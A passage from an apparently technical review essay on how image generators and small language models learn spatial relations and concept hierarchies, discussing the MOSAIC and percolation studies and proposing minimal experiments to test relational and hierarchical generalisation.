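The T5 version still drew the right objects but put them in the wrong places. Adding "the" before the second shape changed the shape word's vector in a way that resembled a change of relation. On average across all the prompts, where left and right should cancel out, the first object was 34 pixels left of the second in an image 128 pixels wide.

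Wang and colleagues attribute the fragility to reading the relation and the object from the same vector. This may not fully explain it, because the CLIP version also relied mainly on the second shape word yet coped well with the changes. The narrow training captions probably matter too, since a generator that had seen "the" in many captions could learn to ignore its effect on the other words.

The CLIP result also bears on the failures of 2022. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that CLIP cannot encode word order, and that generators that rely on it therefore get relations wrong. In this experiment, however, a generator trained on CLIP's vectors for individual words recovered the order well enough to place the objects. So CLIP's text model does encode word order for simple prompts. That information may be lost when CLIP condenses a caption into one vector and compares it with an image.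 This is consistent with the claim in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) that CLIP captures structure within text and within images but does not use it when connecting the two.

There is less evidence from generators trained on real images. Wang and colleagues examined one, PixArt-Sigma, which did so badly on spatial relations that only 8 of 30 pairs of objects were usable. For the prompt "A dog is on the left of a human", information about the relation came mostly from the relation word and partly from the nouns. Three heads produced gradients that matched spatial relations, but the researchers did not report the effect of switching these heads off.

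### A general relation or a rule for the canvas

"Above" compares the heights of two objects, but the generator uses a simpler rule. The gradient depends only on a patch's height on the canvas, so the relation head in effect encodes just that the first-named object should be high up.

On an empty canvas, this works well. If two objects have random heights, the higher one is in the top half of the picture three quarters of the time. In the remaining quarter, both are in the bottom half, and a preference for high places doesn't help arrange them. Later steps might correct for this, since by then the patches contain information about both objects and the relation head's attention gradually narrows to the place where the first object is forming. The experiments don't show whether the generator uses the second object's position to make this correction.

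Longer descriptions would expose the difference. In "the square is above the circle and the circle is above the triangle", the circle must be below the square and above the triangle. Two gradients that pull it in opposite directions might leave it in the middle, which happens to be correct. But in a column of five objects, the gradients would pull both the second and the fourth up once and down once, so they would not by themselves put the second above the fourth.

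The training data may contain another shortcut. According to the paper's description of the dataset, the first-named shape was always red and the second always blue. A generator could then learn where to put the red object instead of where to put the first-named one. Some of the paper's example prompts name a blue object first, so the generators may have learned more than this, or the description may simplify the data. Separate scores for red-first and blue-first prompts would show whether the generators rely on colour.

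The comparison CLIP learned in the same-different task is more plausibly a general relation. It worked for objects at different positions, new shapes and colours, and realistic scenes, and one direction represented "same" whatever the objects were. But it covers only a symmetric relation. Also, four of the five other networks did nearly as well on the drawings but could not transfer the comparison.

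A direct test of "above" would be to fix a circle near the top of the canvas and have the generator add a square above it. A generator that only follows a vertical gradient, placing the square high on the canvas, could put it beside the circle. A generator that compares the two shapes' positions would have to fit the square into the narrow strip above the circle.

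## Whether attribute results carry over to hierarchies and relations

Experiments on size and colour support conclusions about "robin" or "left of" only through an argument with two premises:

1. Networks learn independent attributes in a certain way. For example, they learn attributes with a stronger signal sooner.
2. Hierarchical and relational concepts share the structure that makes networks learn attributes in this way.

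If both premises are true, networks learn hierarchies and relations in the same way as simple attributes. The experiments support premise 1 for small image generators. Premise 2 needs a separate check for each finding, because the findings rely on different assumptions. Concept signal is useful only if one concept can change without changing the others. Multiplying accuracies is valid only if the errors are independent. The evidence for hidden capabilities depends on researchers knowing which change to a representation should produce the missing combination.

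### Signal and learning speed

The concept signal that Park and colleagues used in their study of size and colour measures the effect of changing one concept alone. That is impossible for "animal", so the closest counterpart for hierarchies is the singular value, which set the learning order for canaries, salmon, oaks and roses in the network of Saxe and colleagues. If one of the network's modes divides n items into two equal groups, its singular value is

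s = (√n / 2) × (distance between the average outputs of the two groups).

In balanced data with independent attributes, every attribute divides all the items, so n is the same for each attribute and only the distance affects the relative size of their singular values. For example, if four items come in two colours and two sizes, and colour changes the output by 4 while size changes it by 2, the singular values are 4 and 2, in the same ratio as the changes in output.

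In a hierarchy, n is smaller towards the bottom of the tree because each distinction divides fewer items. The average property lists of animals and plants are √3 ≈ 1.73 apart, and those of the canary and the salmon are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The two distinctions are almost equally strong by distance, but their singular values are 1.73 and 1 because the first divides four items and the second only two.

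Learning order in a hierarchy therefore depends on how many examples a distinction applies to and how much it changes them. The size-and-colour experiments could not reveal the effect of frequency, because the training data contained as many small objects as blue ones. Yang and colleagues' theory for independent concepts does include frequency. For their one-layer network, it divides the squared signal by the number of concepts, which amounts to multiplying it by the share of examples that contain the concept.

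The rule that networks learn strong statistical patterns first carries over well to hierarchies, at least in simplified networks. But it does not determine which level of a hierarchy they learn first, because the usual order for trees of kinds is the reverse of the order Favero and colleagues found for trees of parts.

The signal for a relation depends on which objects fill the roles. Swapping a red circle and a blue square changes many pixels, swapping two circles in similar reds changes few, and swapping identical circles changes none. A single signal for "left of" would therefore have to be an average over pairs of objects. Relations also differ in frequency. In the captions of LAION-2B, a large image collection used to train many generators, Jeong and colleagues found "in front of" more than ten times as often as "left of" or "right of". No one appears to have tested whether signal sets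 how fast a generator learns a relation. Researchers could do this by varying how similar the objects are and measuring how long a generator takes to order them correctly.

### Multiplying accuracies

Okawa and colleagues explained sudden success on a combination of attributes by multiplying the accuracies of the individual attributes. This gives the wrong answer for nested concepts. Suppose a generator that receives the prompt "robin" draws a bird in 80% of images and a robin in 60%. Every robin is a bird, so both labels are right in 60% of images, whereas multiplying the two accuracies gives 48%. The correct calculation multiplies 80% by 75%, the share of those birds that are robins.

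Accuracy at the lowest level of a hierarchy can still rise steeply, because the accuracies at each level multiply. In a four-level hierarchy, if accuracy at each level (given that the level above is right) rises from 50% to 90%, overall accuracy at the lowest level rises from 6% to 66%. But the steep rise requires all four levels to improve at about the same time. A network that learns broad distinctions well before narrow ones would improve in several steps.

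Multiplication applies more naturally to relations. A red circle to the left of a blue square requires two shapes, two colours and one order. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the rest, the whole scene is right 59% of the time. But the order is not independent of the objects, because it counts as correct only when they are. Relations therefore tend to appear last, as they did in the generators that Wang and colleagues trained. Park and colleagues reproduce an example in which successively larger versions of an image generator drew an astronaut, then also a horse, and finally the astronaut riding the horse. This sequence fits their account, but the relation's dependence on the objects could also explain it.

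### Capability before behaviour

Park and colleagues say that a model can alter a concept if, for any class in its training data, it can produce the class that differs only in that concept. The definition covers a change from robin to owl, since "bird" stays the same, but not a change from bird to fish, since a fish cannot be a robin. For relations, the natural equivalent is to swap the two objects and keep everything else about the scene the same.

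Researchers have made such exchanges in fully trained models. They moved a circle to the other side of a square by changing one vector in an image generator, and switched who lives where by exchanging tags in a language model. These results do not show whether the exchanges would have worked earlier in training, before the models responded correctly to ordinary prompts. Testing this would require repeating the interventions on copies saved during training, as Park and colleagues did for small blue circles. The claim that capability comes before behaviour is untested for both hierarchies and relations.

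Their other method, exaggerating the prompt, is also hard to apply to relations and hierarchies. A researcher can ask for a more intense blue, but asking for a stronger "left of" might only move the objects further apart, and "is a bird" has no stronger version.

### The MOSAIC experiments

Jeong and colleagues came closest to a direct test for relations. They trained diffusion models on MOSAIC, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes viewed from above, in which no object hides another. It has three parts:

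- Colour assignment: a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours.
- Spatial relations: a sphere in one of ten colours, at one of ten angles to a brown reference sphere.
- Counting: one to ten spheres, all in the same one of ten colours.

Each part has 100 combinations. The models received each value as a list of nine 0s and one 1, so the input contained no information about which colours or angles are similar.

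The researchers first checked whether the models could learn the individual values in simpler scenes. In the scenes for relations and counting, colour did not vary. The models exceeded 90% accuracy on colour assignment and spatial relations with 2,000 to 100,000 training images, even when the most common value appeared 7.5 times as often as the rarest. Counting was nearly perfect with 2,000 images, which the models had memorised, but much worse with 10,000 or 50,000, and recovered with 100,000.

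To test new combinations, Jeong and colleagues arranged the 100 combinations of colour and angle in a ten-by-ten grid and removed 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 diagonals of ten from the training set. Each colour still appears at five angles with five diagonals removed, and at two angles with eight removed. They kept the training set at about 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 images.

Accuracy on the held-out combinations fell as more diagonals were removed. Larger training sets helped but did not prevent the fall, and accuracy levelled off with longer training. It fell least for colour assignment and most sharply for spatial relations, although the models still did well on the combinations in their training data.

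The errors also differed. With half of the combinations missing, the models confused similar colours, such as purple with red or blue, and typically drew one sphere too many or too few. When they got spatial relations wrong, the angles followed no clear pattern. Jeong and colleagues conclude that relations are harder to recombine than counts, and counts harder than colours.

### What makes the MOSAIC results hard to interpret

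These results show that a generator able to recombine size and colour can still fail to recombine other concepts. They are weaker evidence that relations cause the failure.

MOSAIC also differs from earlier studies in how it gives concepts to the models. Earlier studies drew colours from a continuous range and gave the model the exact values, so the training examples covered the space densely. MOSAIC uses ten separate labels. Farid and colleagues had already found that replacing exact values with labels makes recombination less stable for single shapes, so part of the difference from the earlier studies may come from the labels rather than the second object. But the labels cannot explain why relations did worse than colours within MOSAIC, since both have ten labels.

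The choice of missing combinations may explain some of that gap. According to the paper's list of diagonals, removing five of them takes away five neighbouring angles from each colour. Red spheres, for example, appear only at angles between 36° and 198°, measured anticlockwise from the right, so the models never see one below the brown sphere or directly to its right, and have to generalise to that half of the circle. In the colour task, red spheres never appear with red, green, blue, yellow or purple cubes, but they still appear with orange and cyan ones, which are close to some of the missing colours. Removing every other angle instead would show how much it matters that the missing angles are neighbours.

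A more basic problem is that the roles in MOSAIC never change. The brown sphere is always the reference, and the other sphere's angle is always measured from it. "At 216° to the brown sphere" therefore works much like an attribute of the coloured sphere, and holding out red at 216° resembles holding out small blue circles. In one variant, the researchers put the brown sphere in the centre of a fixed grid, so each angle corresponded to one region of the picture. A model could then place the other sphere without comparing it with anything. Accuracy on angles improved modestly, but accuracy on colours fell once about half of the combinations were missing, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

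Another variant had no relation. Each scene contained two of ten kinds of object, such as a laptop and a dog, and an image counted as correct if it showed both. Accuracy on unseen pairs again fell rapidly, and the models often drew a single object. The models therefore had trouble with new combinations of objects even when no relation was involved.

The scores come from ordinary prompts, without interventions or classifier-free guidance, so some MOSAIC models might be able to produce the missing scenes by other means. Jeong and colleagues replaced the component that processes the conditioning with one they had trained separately to keep the labels distinct. This helped only a little, which suggests that the failure lies deeper in the generator but does not rule out a hidden capability there.

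### A language of entities, classes and properties

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, built a simple hierarchy and some relational structure into an artificial language. It has 900 entities, like "man" or "lawyer", in ten classes, like "human". Each class has its own 1,800 properties, and each entity gets a random 15% of its class's properties. Some properties are descriptive, like "tall". Others are relative and determine which subjects and objects a verb can connect. Sentences do not name the classes, so a network has to infer them from the properties that entities share.

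The researchers trained a transformer to write sentences in this language and to unscramble others. It learned in three phases. After about 100 training steps, its sentences were grammatical. At about 1,000 steps, the share of sentences whose verb suited the subject and object rose from almost zero to almost 100%. Accuracy on descriptive properties stayed near 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, until around 10,000 steps, then slowly rose to 30–35%. The researchers estimate that memorizing the training pairs would give about 15%, and 20% at best. The network had therefore begun to match entities with properties it had never seen them paired with.

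Their explanation treats the language as a graph that links an entity to a property whenever the two occur together in the training data. Suppose the data link "man" to "walk" and "stoic", "lawyer" to "walk", and "telephone" to "ring". "Lawyer" and "stoic" never occur together, but a path connects them through "walk" and "man". No path connects "lawyer" to "ring". A network that follows such paths can infer that lawyers may be stoic but do not ring.

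With few links, the graph consists of many small clusters, and most valid pairs have no path between them. As links accumulate at random, a large cluster forms quite suddenly, an effect called percolation. For E entities and K properties, this happens at about

√(E × K) links,

which is √(900 × 18,000) ≈ 4,025 here. Quadrupling the number of properties doubles this threshold, so the third phase should start after twice as many training steps.

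As the theory predicted, when Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties, the start of the third phase shifted in proportion to the square root of that number, and the point at which the network learned the verbs did not move. The theory does not predict the starting point itself. The complete graph has about 243,000 links, 60 times the threshold, and the starting point also depends on how many times the network has to see a link to learn it. For unscrambling sentences with descriptive properties, quadrupling the number of properties delayed improvement by a factor of eight rather than two, which the researchers cannot explain.

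This is the best evidence that a theory of sudden learning can extend beyond independent attributes. It also suggests a cause other than multiplication, because several tasks improved at about the same time, shortly after the network had learned a structure they all needed. But the hierarchy has only one level, and the network was not taught anything about a class as a whole.

The verb tests do not measure roles either. Scrambling a sentence removes the information about who did what to whom, so a network can succeed by learning which words fit together. Still, the network learned which verbs fit before it learned which descriptions fit, so relational information is not always learned last.

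### The case for simple setups

The main argument for simple setups is that researchers fully control the training data. These setups can also reveal events that standard measurements miss. In Park and colleagues' experiments, plotting the accuracies for size and colour against each other showed when the model had learned to vary the two separately. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy curve showed this.

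Simple setups also produce predictions that researchers can check elsewhere. For example, Yang and colleagues looked for swing-by dynamics in a diffusion model. Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for shared structures behind sudden improvements in Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training.

This is a good defence of using attribute experiments to generate hypotheses. It does not establish premise 2, because an experiment without hierarchies or second objects cannot show how adding them would change the results. The obvious remedy is to add one missing structure at a time and control everything else.

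### A minimal test for relations

Three shapes in three colours give nine kinds of object. Each picture would show two different kinds, with a caption saying that one is left of the other or above it. The 9 × 8 = 72 ordered pairs and two relations give 144 scenes. For each relation, the training data would contain one order of every pair, and the test would use the reverse order, so each set would have 72 scenes. If the generator trains on "red circle left of blue square", it has to draw "blue square left of red circle" in the test.

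Every object should appear in both roles during training. If researchers ranked the nine objects and always put the higher-ranked one on the left, the highest would never appear on the right. They could instead arrange the objects in a circle and put each one to the left of the next four, so that it appears four times on each side. For "above", they could reverse the order within each pair, so that the captions mention every pair both ways round. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that, on both artificial and natural data, generators generalized spatial relations better when their training sets covered the possibilities more completely and evenly.

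Among test images that contain both objects, the share with the correct order would distinguish three results.

| Correct order in reversed scenes | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Near 100% | The generator can put familiar objects into roles in an order that it has not seen |
| Near 50% for each pair | The generator arranges the objects along the right axis but does not know which goes where |
| Near 0% | The generator has learned one fixed arrangement for each pair and ignores the order in the caption |

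If the generator often gets the objects themselves wrong, the problem is binding colours to shapes, or drawing two objects at all, rather than the relation. A control could use the same pictures but give the generator each object's position instead of the relation. If the generator succeeded with positions but failed with "left of", that would mean it can draw the reversed scenes but cannot work out the positions from the relation. If it failed with both, that would suggest a more general difficulty with new scenes.

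The same setup can test the three findings about attributes. Making the objects more alike would weaken the signal and should slow learning. Separate scores for shapes, colours and order would show whether their product predicts the share of fully correct scenes. If exchanging the two roles in the generator's representation produced reversed scenes before ordinary prompts did, relations would also have a hidden stage. Even a perfect score would not show whether the generator compares the two objects or just places the first-named one towards one side of the canvas.

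### A minimal test for hierarchies

The corresponding test for a hierarchy is to teach a network a property of a parent category and see whether it applies the property to a child category. Text suits this test better than pictures because a sentence about robins can leave out whether their breasts are red, which a picture would show.

A small language model could learn a made-up vocabulary of eight kinds, each with four subkinds. The training text would state which kind each subkind belongs to, for example that a blick is a dax. It would also give each kind three properties that all its subkinds share, and each subkind one property of its own. The model would then have examples of properties that subkinds inherit from their kind and of subkind properties that don't apply to the whole kind.

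In a short second stage, the model would learn one new fact about one kind, such as "a dax hums". Researchers would then measure how much more likely "hums" becomes after "a blick", a subkind of dax, than after the subkinds of the other seven kinds, relative to before this stage. Repeating this for each kind, starting from the same saved copy of the model, would give 32 cases in which a subkind should inherit the property and 8 × 28 = 224 in which it should not. Teaching everything in one stage would bias the result, because a model trained on many sentences about blicks that never mention humming learns that "hums" is unlikely after "a blick".

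The model might pass this test only because a blick and a dax are similar, since they share three properties. Unlike inclusion, similarity works in both directions, so the researchers should also start from the saved copy, teach the model that a blick hums, and check whether it concludes that a dax does.

If new properties pass from kinds to subkinds but not the other way, the model uses the direction of the hierarchy. If they pass equally well both ways, it generalises by similarity, as Saxe and colleagues' network did when a new property of the canary spread to the salmon. If they do not pass at all, the model stores each fact separately, and any neat geometry among its word vectors does not help with this inference. To look for a hidden capability, researchers could strengthen the direction for "dax" in the representation of "blick" at different points in training. If this made "hums"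 more likely at a stage when the ordinary sentence did not, the model would have a link between subkind and kind that it does not yet use without the intervention.
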